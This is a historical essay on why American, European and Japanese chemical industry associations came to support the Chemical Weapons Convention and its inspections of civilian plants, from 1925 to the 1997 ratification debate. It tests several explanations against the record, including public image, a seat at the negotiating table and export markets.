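# Why the Chemical Industry Backed Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Whether AI Companies Would Do the Same

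## What the Convention asks of chemical companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Governments signed it in Paris in January 1993, and it came into force on 29 April 1997. Its members must destroy any chemical weapons they hold, along with the plants that made them. They must also ensure that nobody on their territory makes new ones, and let international inspectors into private factories to prove this. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a body in The Hague that the treaty created.

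An older agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had outlawed the use of poison gas in war but left states free to develop it, make it and store it, and the major powers went on doing all three. In the early 1970s diplomats began work on a treaty to close that gap. They met at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a forum affiliated with the United Nations in which some 40 countries negotiated directly. The talks took two decades. A report for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), credits the late progress to the waning of the Cold War and to Iraq's large-scale use of chemical weapons against Iran. The negotiators finished in September 1992. (The report came out four years before the treaty took effect, so what it has to tell about inspections is a forecast.)

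### Why the ban reaches civilian factories

Chemical weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't require a large, specialised and very expensive industry. As the Office of Technology Assessment explained, a state can make chemical agents with commercial equipment that almost any country can buy, and nearly all the ingredients have lawful uses in pesticides, medicines, plastics or paints. Such ingredients are usually called dual-use chemicals.

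Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink, but it is also an immediate precursor of mustard agent, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. A drum of it is ordinary in an ink factory, but the contents could be diverted to make weapons. Inspectors have to go into the plants because reconnaissance satellites can't see where the contents go next. Satellites also can't reliably tell a pesticide plant from a weapons plant, since both can use much the same pipes and vessels.

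Before the Convention, arms control treaties hardly affected private firms, because they mostly limited deployed weapons, which belong to governments. The Office of Technology Assessment found only small exceptions. Safeguards under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covered a fairly small number of civilian nuclear sites, and the American ones only because the United States had volunteered them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave Soviet inspectors access to two plants run by American contractors, one in Maryland and one in Utah. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, had no inspectorate. Thakur and Haru (2006), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a volume from the United Nations University, judge that the monitoring of private industry under the 1993 treaty goes deeper than anyone had contemplated before, and that nobody has copied it since.

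### The schedules and the thresholds

The ban covers any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has invented yet. Inspectors can't check everything, so the treaty separately lists the chemicals that are subject to reporting and inspection. The OPCW's corrected text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* sorts these into three schedules, based roughly on how close each chemical is to being a weapon and how much of it legitimate industry makes.

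Schedule 1 lists warfare agents, such as sarin, VX and mustard, and the precursors only a step away from them. These chemicals have little or no peaceful use. A state may keep at most one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical attack. Very few companies handle them. The exceptions the Office of Technology Assessment cited were a few pharmaceutical firms with toxic anticancer drugs.

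Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Part A lists toxic chemicals, and Part B lists precursors such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in large quantities. Armies used two of these, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, as gases in the First World War, and factories now make them for ordinary industrial purposes.

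A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of "discrete organic chemicals", meaning more or less any identifiable carbon compound apart from carbon's oxides, its sulfides and metal carbonates. The Convention doesn't list these chemicals individually, and a plant in this group may never have handled a scheduled chemical. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt, so oil refineries are not covered. The rules are stricter for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because those elements are the basic building blocks of chemical agents.

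For each group of chemicals, the treaty sets a quantity above which a site must submit a declaration. It usually sets a higher quantity above which the site must also accept routine inspections. All amounts below are per calendar year.

| Group | What counts | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | Every government-approved facility; laboratories making less than 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt | The same facilities |
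| Schedule 2, Part A: the agent BZ | Production, processing or consumption | More than 1 kg | More than 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, Part A: other toxic chemicals | Production, processing or consumption | More than 100 kg | More than 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, Part B: precursors | Production, processing or consumption | More than 1 tonne | More than 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
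| Other organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | More than 200 tonnes across the site, or more than 30 tonnes of one phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine compound in one plant | More than 200 tonnes on either count |

These figures follow the treaty. The 1993 congressional report gives the same figures, except that its summary table puts the inspection threshold for Schedule 1 at 10 kg. That number seems to come from a different rule. Each state may run one small plant for Schedule 1 chemicals, limited only by the national ceiling of one tonne, and any other approved facility may make at most 10 kg a year. A footnote in the same report gives the correct threshold for laboratories, 100 g. India's National Authority, the NACWC, tells companies that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. That is exactly right for Schedule 2, but for Schedule 3 the ratio is less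 than seven.

An ink maker that uses 800 kg of thiodiglycol a year has nothing to declare. At 3 tonnes it must file a declaration every year, and at 12 tonnes it is also subject to inspection. These rules apply even if the company only buys the solvent, because consumption counts under Schedule 2. Consumption doesn't count under Schedule 3, so a factory can use any quantity of phosgene without declaring its site, as long as someone else produced it. One quiet year wouldn't exempt the ink maker, because a Schedule 2 plant is covered if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or is expected to in the next. Mixtures that contain only a low concentration of the chemical are generally exempt.

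For Schedule 2, the OPCW text requires a detailed declaration. It must give the owner's name, the address, the building, the plant's main activities and its production capacity for each declared chemical. It must also state how much the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, how much it expects to handle next year and when, and what the chemical is for, including the types of product and the countries that receive direct exports. If the company later adds to its plans, its government must report the change at least five days before the work starts. Schedule 3 plants report their output only in broad bands, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, and for the fourth group a count of plants and an approximate total are enough.

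### Routine and challenge inspections

A routine inspection checks that a site's declaration is true, without anyone having accused the company or its government of wrongdoing. The Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, first visits a Schedule 2 site to judge how much risk it poses, then decides how often and how thoroughly to inspect it. It selects Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants at random, with weights that spread inspections fairly around the world. The treaty limits the number and length of these visits, and a facility agreement normally settles the details for Schedule 2 sites in advance.

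The Office of Technology Assessment expected a typical inspection team to have six to ten people, including a chemical engineer, a process engineer, an analytical chemist and interpreters. The team looks at the places where raw materials arrive, the feed lines, the outside of the reaction vessels, the controls and the waste handling. Inspectors also take samples, or have plant staff take them, and analyse them for scheduled chemicals that the site has not declared. Finally, they check the records to see whether the amounts the plant received match the amounts it used, stored or shipped. Each check makes up for a weakness in the others. Special corrosion-resistant reactors might reveal a weapons plant, but a government that cared little for its workers' safety could use standard ones, so the team needs samples too.

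The inspection team's powers depend on the type of plant. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors must check that no one is making Schedule 1 chemicals, that the declared quantities are correct and that no chemicals have been diverted to a prohibited use. Sampling is a standard part of the visit, and the inspected state must provide the relevant records. At Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, inspectors check the declaration and look for Schedule 1 chemicals. Sampling is optional, and inspectors see records only if they and the inspected state agree that the records would help.

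Any member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty may request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, whether or not the site is declared. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The inspected state must allow the inspectors some access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country (the 1993 report gives 102 hours, counted from the announcement), though it may shield anything unrelated to the suspicion.

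Most chemical companies are unlikely to face a challenge inspection. A challenge amounts to a public accusation against a government, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that states would "waste" one on a site already open to routine visits. The early record supports this: *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker's assessment for the treaty's fourth anniversary, noted that no state had yet requested one. Tucker, who had been on the staff of the 1993 report, also pointed out that the American law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exemption the treaty doesn't contain.

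### Who answers for a company

The Convention binds states. A company has no direct duty to the OPCW, and if it hides a reactor or files a false figure, its government is in breach. This also holds for foreign-owned firms, which mattered in the United States because they accounted for roughly a third of chemical production there in the early 1990s.

Each member state must turn the treaty into domestic law. It must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids to the state, with criminal penalties, and set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW. In practice, a company fills in its government's forms and the government sends the information to the OPCW in The Hague. In Britain, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) does this job under powers from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. According to its guidance, most declared sites, though not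 all, are open to inspection.

### How many companies

The United States had about 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants in 1993, with roughly a third of the world's capacity. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 200 to 300 of them produced, processed or consumed more than the threshold quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical, about 1,000 produced more than the threshold quantity of a Schedule 3 chemical, and at least 10,000 passed the threshold for other organic chemicals. If those estimates were right, a majority of the country's chemical manufacturers would have to file declarations, accept inspectors or both. So would some car, electronics, paper, mining and photography firms that had probably never thought of themselves as part of the chemical industry.

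The report called these numbers preliminary and took them from an interview with a single consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, at a time when the government had no complete register of the plants concerned. Many smaller firms didn't know the treaty would apply to them. When the agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars on their new duties in early 1993, 110 attended. According to Tucker, the law Congress later passed to implement the treaty sharply limited how many plants had to declare themselves and receive routine inspections. The figure of 10,000 is therefore best read as what people expected in 1993, when the industry was deciding how hard to support ratification, rather than as the number of plants the treaty eventually covered.

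Even on those estimates, inspectors would visit few plants in any given year. The report projected that there would be 250 to 400 inspectors for more than 25,000 plants worldwide, and that they would spend most of their time in the first five to ten years on the destruction of old weapons and the factories that had made them. Most companies on the list would have to file a form each year and would have a small chance of a visit.

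## What the industry said and did, from 1925 to 1993

American chemical companies at first opposed chemical arms control. Some had made poison gas in the First World War, and they later lobbied the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the lobbying worked, and the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

Industry doesn't explain the whole half-century delay in ratification, though. By 1970 the White House wanted to ratify the Protocol, but a dispute within the government held it up. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, described the dispute in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992). The administration sent the Protocol to the Senate in August 1970 but maintained that it did not ban armies from using riot control gases and herbicides. The committee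 disliked that reading and kept the Protocol from the Senate floor for more than four years.

Meanwhile the industry had changed its mind, which the Office of Technology Assessment attributes to the public outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in the Vietnam War. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main American trade association, began to support negotiations for a global ban. In the early 1990s its 180 member companies owned more than 90 per cent of US chemical production capacity.

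The endorsement of 1978 probably didn't commit anyone to much. Thomas Bernauer, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research who followed the Geneva talks closely, wrote in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) that the industry took an interest in them only at a relatively late stage. Until the end of the 1970s, the Soviet Union and its allies held that states could largely police themselves. As late as 1984, they refused to let inspectors check that factories weren't making weapons. So an American company that favoured a ban in 1978 had little reason to expect inspectors in its plants.

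### Early contacts in Europe

In Europe, people who worked on arms control were talking to chemists and visiting factories well before the trade associations took formal positions. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) describes a working party of experts from East and West that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) hosted from 1970 to 1972. It studied "phosphorus accountancy", the idea that careful records of phosphorus might show whether a country was making nerve agents such as sarin, which contain the element.

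From 1974 Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, ran workshops on the technical and legal problems of a chemical weapons ban. Participants toured chemical plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States in the late 1970s, and in the Netherlands, East Germany and elsewhere in the 1980s. Negotiators could use the workshops to try out ideas that weren't ready for the official talks, and people from industry could tell them what would work in a plant. In 1991 SIPRI and Pugwash published a joint study of how to verify the uses of thiodiglycol, the mustard gas precursor found in ink.

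Trapp had worked at SIPRI and later at the OPCW, so he was describing his colleagues' efforts and may give them generous credit. A plant also gives up much less by showing scientists around for a day than by admitting inspectors as the law requires. Still, the visits show that some companies, including West German ones, were willing to let outsiders in to discuss a ban about a decade before their associations endorsed one.

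### The statements of 1987

The associations took positions on the treaty once it looked likely. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced that his country would accept challenge inspections at short notice, with no right of refusal. This removed a long-standing obstacle to the talks. On 12 October CMA's board of directors adopted a policy of working for the treaty. On 7 December CEFIC, the association of European chemical industry federations, issued its own statement, and the Japanese association took a similar position.

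Bernauer attributes the timing to the negotiations, which sped up from 1986 and 1987 and suddenly gave companies the prospect of a treaty. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, concludes that political change in the Soviet Union had a critical influence on the creation of the inspectorate. This evidence suggests that the industry responded to the breakthrough on inspection rather than causing it, and then worked on the details.

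CMA's support came with reservations. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions only the commitment to work for the treaty, but Bernauer reports that in return the board urged the American government to press for protection of confidential business information. The board also opposed any expansion of the checks then planned to make sure that civilian plants weren't producing weapons, and said that a foolproof system of routine verification was not feasible. By Bernauer's account, CEFIC and the Japanese association expressed similar views, and most of the associations advised the negotiators on inspection rules, reporting methods and protecting confidential information.

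CMA also set up a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from ten major companies, which met regularly with American officials. Will Carpenter, a vice president of Monsanto's agricultural business, chaired it. In a May 1992 letter, printed with the record of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, CMA reported that people from its member companies had travelled to Geneva frequently over the previous five years and had consulted other countries' delegations as well as their own. It also said that member companies had hosted some of the five trial inspections held in the United States by then, and that CMA had forged a common position among the industry associations of different countries.

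There is other evidence for the meetings. Bernauer records that industry experts from the United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan met in Switzerland in 1987, 1988 and 1989. In the last week of June 1989, five associations, including CMA and CEFIC, held talks in Geneva with one another and with the delegations. It is harder to establish whether CMA led its foreign counterparts to the common position, as its letter implies. The claim comes from CMA itself, and CEFIC had declared its support within two months of CMA.

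### The suppliers of Iraq and Libya

The associations offered their help in Geneva, but some companies had been selling equipment and ingredients to governments that wanted chemical weapons. Iraq's use of gas against Iran led Western and socialist governments to restrict exports of certain chemicals. From 1985, some Western and neutral countries coordinated their controls through the Australia Group, which had 20 members by the end of 1989. Companies in those countries received a warning list of more than 40 chemicals, most of them pesticide ingredients, and nine chemicals were under formal control. Bernauer notes that governments tightened their rules further after the supply lines to Iraq, and later to Libya, became known.

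The Libyan case became a West German scandal. Libya was allegedly building a plant at Rabta to make chemical weapons, using mainly Western equipment, and the West German company Imhausen-Chemie was at the centre of the affair. *Proliferation Imhausen Rabta affair*, a Belgian peace-research study that went online in 2018, traces the supply route from Imhausen through Antwerp to Rabta.

According to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Annual Conference on Chemical Warfare* (1990), the West German government responded in February 1989, when the cabinet proposed changes to the foreign trade law. Draft legislation followed in May but met opposition in parliament's Economics Committee, and the final version came only in May 1990. Bernauer adds that by the end of 1989 West Germany had amended its War Weapons Control Act to outlaw activities that the coming treaty would forbid.

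The industry responded publicly by promising to police itself. In September 1989 the chemical associations of West Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Switzerland, Japan and the United States all announced that they had set up voluntary arrangements to monitor their members' sales, or were about to. Bernauer gives details only for CMA's programme. It was to cover 175 firms, which would review their export procedures, keep records of all exports of sensitive chemicals and report suspicious orders to the government. The same associations supported the treaty, and their members' customers had become part of the problem.

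The dates make it doubtful that the Libyan scandal pushed European industry into supporting inspection. CEFIC declared its support in December 1987, more than a year before the Rabta affair moved the cabinet in Bonn to act. The sales to Iraq are a more likely cause, because export controls aimed at Iraq's suppliers were already in place by 1985, but neither Bernauer nor the Office of Technology Assessment connects those sales to CEFIC's statement. The Libyan affair does seem to have made governments want the industry's cooperation more urgently, which led to the largest meeting of the period.

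### The Canberra conference

On 6 March 1989 the American secretary of state, James Baker, announced that Australia would host an international conference of governments and chemical companies. Its original subject was the trade in ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons. Many non-aligned countries saw export controls as a way to keep technology from them, and the proposed conference got a cool reception. Fearing a boycott, the organisers changed the theme. In June the Australian foreign minister told the Geneva delegations that the conference's purpose was to support the treaty. Even so, the Group of 21, which spoke for the non-aligned countries in the talks, warned in August against using the meeting to promote export restrictions.

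The Government-Industry Conference against Chemical Weapons met in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. The Office of Technology Assessment counted some 400 delegates from more than 60 countries. Bernauer gives 66 states, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, a report from that week, gives 70 governments. The industry representatives spoke for about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. (The newspaper made this 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers, which is a much bigger claim, since a few large companies own most of the capacity and there are thousands of small ones.)

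The industry's joint statement had seven points. It expressed "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and called for the destruction of all existing stockpiles and the plants that made them. The industry representatives promised to work with governments towards a global ban and to keep talking with them until the treaty was in force. They also asked for a treaty that would protect the free and non-discriminatory exchange of chemicals and technology. Bernauer observed that they agreed with most developing countries on this point.

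Tom Reynolds, the chief Australian industry delegate, told the Los Angeles Times that the global chemical industry had never before made a joint statement. By the newspaper's account, American, European, Japanese and Australian industry had negotiated privately for months, and the last difficulty was winning over Third World countries that feared a ban would hold back their economic development. The accounts differ on who endorsed the text. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes it to trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe. The newspaper's list of parties also included Iran and Iraq, along with European industries linked to Libya's weapons programme. A text that all of them could accept can't have been very restrictive, and it left the inspection rules to the negotiators.

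The same report states that the major producers had previously been divided over inspections, but does not identify which producers took which side. There is little evidence that the split was between Americans and Europeans. Bernauer described CEFIC's views as similar to CMA's, and the Office of Technology Assessment treats the associations as a bloc from Canberra onwards. The companies did face different circumstances, since West German companies had a public scandal and a new export law to deal with, while American companies were preparing for a ratification fight in the Senate. But there is no obvious disagreement between the two associations about what inspectors should be allowed to do.

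### The industry forum in Geneva

At Canberra the industry representatives also announced a permanent forum in Geneva to replace their informal meetings. Bernauer understood that it would include companies from all over the world, not only from industrialised countries. But the six participating associations listed by the Office of Technology Assessment all come from industrialised countries: CMA, CEFIC, the British Chemical Industries Association and the national associations of Japan, Canada and Australia. The British association took part both directly and through CEFIC. West Germany's is not listed, so CEFIC presumably represented it.

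The forum met regularly with the negotiators. The Office of Technology Assessment credits it with several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections may be and protect confidential business information, and says industry experts helped shape the procedures for inspecting commercial plants. Carpenter said his group had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty required. He was not a neutral judge, but the diplomats had good reason to listen, since probably few of them knew how a chemical plant keeps its production records or where to take a sample safely.

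### The proposal of June 1991

In June 1991 the industry asked for more inspection than governments were planning. On 20 June the Conference on Disarmament (1991) instructed its chemical weapons committee to strive for a final agreement by 1992, so there was still time to change the convention's text, but not much.

The draft treaty's checks on industry centred on plants that produced dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. CMA and its foreign counterparts urged the negotiators to allow inspections of every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their precursors, whatever it actually made. Inspectors would choose among these plants at random.

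Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 plants that make listed chemicals and 900 that could be switched to making them, and that inspectors can make 50 visits a year. Under the narrower scheme, each of the 100 plants has a 50% chance of a visit each year, and the other 900 are never inspected. Under the industry's scheme, every plant has a 5% chance. A government that wants to hide weapons production can no longer safely use an ordinary factory that declares nothing. The companies that make listed chemicals get fewer visits, and the burden of inspection falls on more countries.

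The Office of Technology Assessment lists the fairer distribution and the deterrent effect as advantages of the plan. The offer depended on the negotiators writing inspection procedures that let companies protect their legitimate business interests.

This seems to conflict with the policy of October 1987, when CMA's board opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian plants. The two positions would be consistent if the board had objected to deeper inspection of its own members' plants, and the associations in 1991 wanted more plants inspected, each less intensively. Bernauer's summary of the 1987 statement is too short to show whether that was so. CMA may also have changed its mind, after four years of meetings and several trial inspections had given it a better idea of what a visit would involve.

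Governments cut the proposal back. The American government liked it at first, but began to worry that opening every capable plant to routine inspection would also open some highly sensitive military sites that produced or stored chemicals covered by the treaty. American negotiators therefore narrowed the definition of plants subject to routine inspection.

Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition, because they expected inspections to harm their young chemical industries. Ahmad Kamal (1989), Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, had already complained in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* that the negotiations did not fully reflect developing countries' concerns about the concepts underlying the treaty.

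The Office of Technology Assessment's account of the proposal relies on articles by Carpenter and by Kyle Olson, who had been CMA's spokesman at Canberra. In June 1992 the chairman of the chemical weapons committee sent delegations a guide to his draft, the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which confirms that the question remained contentious. By then the delegations had basically agreed on the rules for plants that handled scheduled chemicals, but they still had no consensus on monitoring "other chemical production facilities", and the chairman had to propose a compromise of his own.

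The result appears to be the fourth group of plants in the finished treaty, those that make unlisted organic chemicals. Inspectors choose among these plants partly at random, much as the industry had suggested. But the group is defined by what plants produce in a year, not what they could produce, so a small, versatile plant that could make a nerve agent falls outside it if its ordinary output stays below the threshold. The negotiators had widened the inspections considerably, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted, though not as far as the industry had proposed.

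### Trade secrets and military secrets

The American reversal fits a more general point in a footnote by the Office of Technology Assessment. The office said that American negotiators often stressed the industry's worries about confidential business information, but that protecting national security secrets from foreign spies was a much greater problem in the talks. The problem was worst for challenge inspections, which could reach military and intelligence sites.

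By contrast, Bernauer, writing at the end of 1989, named the loss of commercial secrets as one of the two main concerns about intrusive inspection, along with the political abuse of challenge inspections. He mentioned military secrets only in a footnote, which said that delegations had occasionally raised them. Both accounts may be accurate. Bernauer was recording what delegations said, and a government that wants to keep inspectors away from its weapons laboratories may prefer to talk about its chemical companies' trade secrets.

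The chairman's note of 1992 supports the Office of Technology Assessment's account. It describes long disputes over how a country could protect "sensitive installations" during a challenge inspection. Some delegations wanted to give the inspected country only a few hours to prepare before it granted access, while others wanted 72 or 144 hours, and someone had suggested six months. One group argued that in some cases inspectors should see the site only from an aircraft. The note attributes these positions to national security interests, and by then the Soviet Union, long the main opponent of intrusive inspection, no longer existed. For about the last year of the talks, some governments, including the American one, were more reluctant than the chemical associations to open certain sites to inspectors.

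### The position in 1993, and the question of motive

When the treaty opened for signature in January 1993, CMA planned to support it through ratification. One analyst quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, though, said the industry thought it could accept the treaty only if governments drew up the inspection procedures carefully and followed them scrupulously. The office expected few chemical producers to oppose ratification openly, since a ban was popular with the public. It expected them to concentrate instead on the American law that would implement the treaty and on the detailed rules still under negotiation in The Hague.

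CMA's members were mostly the companies that could afford to send people to Geneva. It could fairly claim to represent most of the country's chemical production capacity, but not every small manufacturer. Other trade associations, including those for specialty chemical, pesticide and drug makers, were likely to join the debate over the new law.

The dates and public positions in this record are fairly secure, but the industry's motives are less certain. Trade associations wrote these statements for governments and the public, and an association that wanted to weaken the inspections from the inside could have signed much the same ones. The fullest explanation of CMA's change of position in 1978 comes from a report written fifteen years later, which cites Olson for part of it. Minutes of board meetings, or letters between the companies and their associations, would be better evidence of what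 the executives wanted. Without them, the best test of any explanation is whether it fits what the companies did, including their request in 1991 for more inspection than governments would accept.

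## Explanations of the industry's support, tested against the record

The Office of Technology Assessment gave three reasons why CMA began to support a ban in 1978. American companies no longer made chemical weapons, they would do better to help shape a treaty than to have a bad one imposed on them, and opposing a ban would have hurt their public image. Industry testimony and later analysis add three more. Companies wanted access to export markets, they wanted foreign rivals to carry the same burdens, and they already had so much environmental paperwork that a little more made little difference.

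These explanations can all be true at once, but the dates help show when each motive could have mattered. CMA backed a ban in 1978, when no inspectors were expected. In October 1987 it committed itself to a treaty that would bring them, and in 1996 and 1997 it lobbied the Senate to ratify. The European and Japanese associations sided with CMA, so a purely American motive can't fully explain the industry's support.

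### No weapons business left to protect

The companies that sold gas to the army in the First World War would have lost income from a ban. By 1978 their successors had no such income to lose, and the Office of Technology Assessment listed this first among CMA's reasons for its support.

Having no military business explains why the companies didn't fight a ban, but not why they accepted inspection. A pesticide maker with no army contracts loses nothing from a ban on nerve gas, but it may lose a good deal when foreign chemists inspect its plant. The explanation therefore fits 1978 best.

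Military business hadn't entirely disappeared, either. In the 1980s the US Army was again looking for suppliers, and some companies turned it down, so by then their lack of a stake in chemical weapons was partly a choice.

### A seat at the table

The Office of Technology Assessment cites Kyle Olson, CMA's former spokesman, for the second explanation. It fits 1987 well, since CMA's board acted within two months of the Soviet Union's change of position on inspections. But the explanation fits 1978 less well, because no treaty was in sight that could have surprised the companies.

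CMA leaders' statements about trade secrets show the value of the seat. In January 1989 Will Carpenter, the head of CMA's work group, told a scientific meeting that many CMA members had accepted that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the treaty, read the remark aloud at a committee hearing on 15 April 1997 and asked CMA's president, Frederick Webber, whether this was still the association's position. Webber said it was not, explaining that Carpenter had spoken in the middle of the negotiations and that the finished text gave companies the protection they needed.

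The exchange suggests that taking part was worthwhile. It is also a problem for the explanation, because Carpenter was already working for the treaty while he still expected his industry to lose some secrets under it. He can't have supported it only because the protections were good enough, though he may have expected to win better ones or thought that a treaty was coming anyway.

A company can also join negotiations in order to weaken the rules. The wish to limit damage explains why CMA sent people to Geneva and much of what they asked for there, but it does not easily explain why they asked in 1991 for inspectors to visit more plants.

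### Public image after Agent Orange and Bhopal

Karen Winzoski's *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (*Nonproliferation Review*, 2011) makes the fullest case that public image was the main cause of the industry's support. Winzoski argues that the industry changed sides largely to repair a reputation damaged by Agent Orange and other scandals of the 1970s and 1980s. She draws on American public policy research, which holds that an industry will support apparently costly regulation if doing so improves its image and so protects its long-term profits.

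The industry's reputation needed plenty of repair. Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, contained a toxic dioxin. Veterans sued the manufacturers, and Monsanto's share of the settlement was about $83 million. At Love Canal in New York State, families found chemicals seeping into their gardens from waste that Hooker Chemical had buried decades before. In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people.

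Companies lost nothing by condemning chemical warfare, so the best evidence for Winzoski's thesis is how they responded when the Army wanted to buy from them. The Army planned a new generation of binary weapons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, these hold two relatively harmless chemicals in separate canisters. The chemicals form a nerve agent only when mixed, either by hand just before use or in the shell during flight. To make the weapons, the Army needed common industrial ingredients from ordinary companies.

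The Army had trouble buying the chemicals it needed for binary weapons. In the spring of 1990 Occidental Chemical was among the firms that refused to sell it thionyl chloride, a common industrial chemical that the Convention later placed on Schedule 3. The government tried to force Occidental to sell, then backed down. In May the United States offered to stop making binary weapons. The refusals may have had little to do with that offer, because the United States was also close to an agreement with the Soviet Union by then.

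Occidental's refusal to sell thionyl chloride to a customer that could take it to court is stronger evidence than a press release. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the refusal cost. The lost order was probably small for a company of Occidental's size, because thionyl chloride has many civilian buyers. Occidental also had more reason than most companies to avoid bad publicity, since its parent company owned Hooker. That supports Winzoski's thesis, but it makes Occidental a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

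Refusing to supply a weapon is also quite different from accepting inspectors, because a company that refuses loses only one order and puts no trade secrets at risk. The refusal came in 1990, more than two years after CMA had committed itself to the treaty. It shows that the attitude was real and lasted, but not what caused the 1987 decision.

The scandals themselves fit the dates better. Vietnam came before CMA's 1978 endorsement. Bhopal came too late to explain that endorsement, but it was still recent in 1987, and it frightened people in Europe and Japan as well as in the United States. Agent Orange was mainly an American scandal, so it wouldn't explain CEFIC's support on its own.

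By 1997 supporting the treaty had risks for a company's image too. Critics told the Senate committee that the industry wanted the treaty so that it could sell dangerous chemicals to rogue states. At the April hearing Webber said that he was outraged, and objected to a remark about "blood money" by the publisher Steve Forbes. A company concerned only with its reputation might have kept quiet at this point. Still, the public was probably on the treaty's side. On the day of the hearing the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) issued a fact sheet, *Industry, business support CWC*, citing a February poll in which 75 per cent of respondents preferred a Senate candidate who favoured ratification. (CWC is the usual abbreviation for the Convention. The White House was campaigning for the treaty, and would hardly have publicised a bad poll.)

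### Export markets

The treaty penalises countries that stay out. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, for the first three years members may export Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members only with a certificate that the buyer will use them lawfully, and after that they may not export them to non-members at all. After five years members may extend the ban to Schedule 3. Senator Joseph Biden, the treaty's main defender at the 1997 hearing, pointed out that the United States had insisted on these penalties under Presidents Reagan and Bush. They were meant to press reluctant states to join. In April 1997 the United States was one of those states, and the treaty was due to take effect on 29 April whether or not it joined.

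CMA made much of the sales its members would lose, but its figure kept changing.

| Date | Source | Amount per year | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | CMA, as Webber recalled it | $600 million | Exports |
| 10 March 1997 | CMA, as quoted by Helms | At most $227 million | Lost sales |
| 15 April 1997 | Webber, correcting the record | $500 million to $600 million | Exports and imports together |
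| 15 April 1997 | White House, citing CMA | $500 million to $600 million | Exports and imports together |
| Undated | White House, citing CMA | $600 million | Sales |

The last row comes from another White House fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. All five figures originated with CMA, so the White House numbers are not independent confirmation. The March and April figures could both be right if imports made up more than half of the two-way total, but nobody said so at the hearing. Losing imports would hurt companies that needed the ingredients, but imports are not lost sales.

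Helms claimed that one pesticide, Amiton, accounted for more than half of the April figure, and that it went almost entirely to countries that hadn't ratified. Those countries would have had no duty to stop buying from the United States. Webber didn't have the numbers, and Helms gave no source for his. Biden asked CMA for a written analysis, but the committee's printed record contains only a note that it was unavailable.

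Even the highest figure, $600 million, is only about 1 per cent of the industry's exports, which Webber put at over $60 billion a year, and $227 million is less than 0.4 per cent. Webber called these losses the tip of the iceberg. Germany had announced new restrictions on chemical trade with non-members from 29 April, and he feared that other barriers would follow. A little under 30 per cent of CMA's members had foreign owners, and Helms doubted that Europeans would put up barriers against companies they owned.

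The threat of lost trade can explain why CMA pushed hard for ratification in 1996 and 1997, but by itself it can't explain the industry's support in 1978 or 1987. A penalty for staying outside a treaty gives a company a reason to want its country to join once the treaty exists, but not a reason to want the treaty in the first place, since without a treaty there is no penalty.

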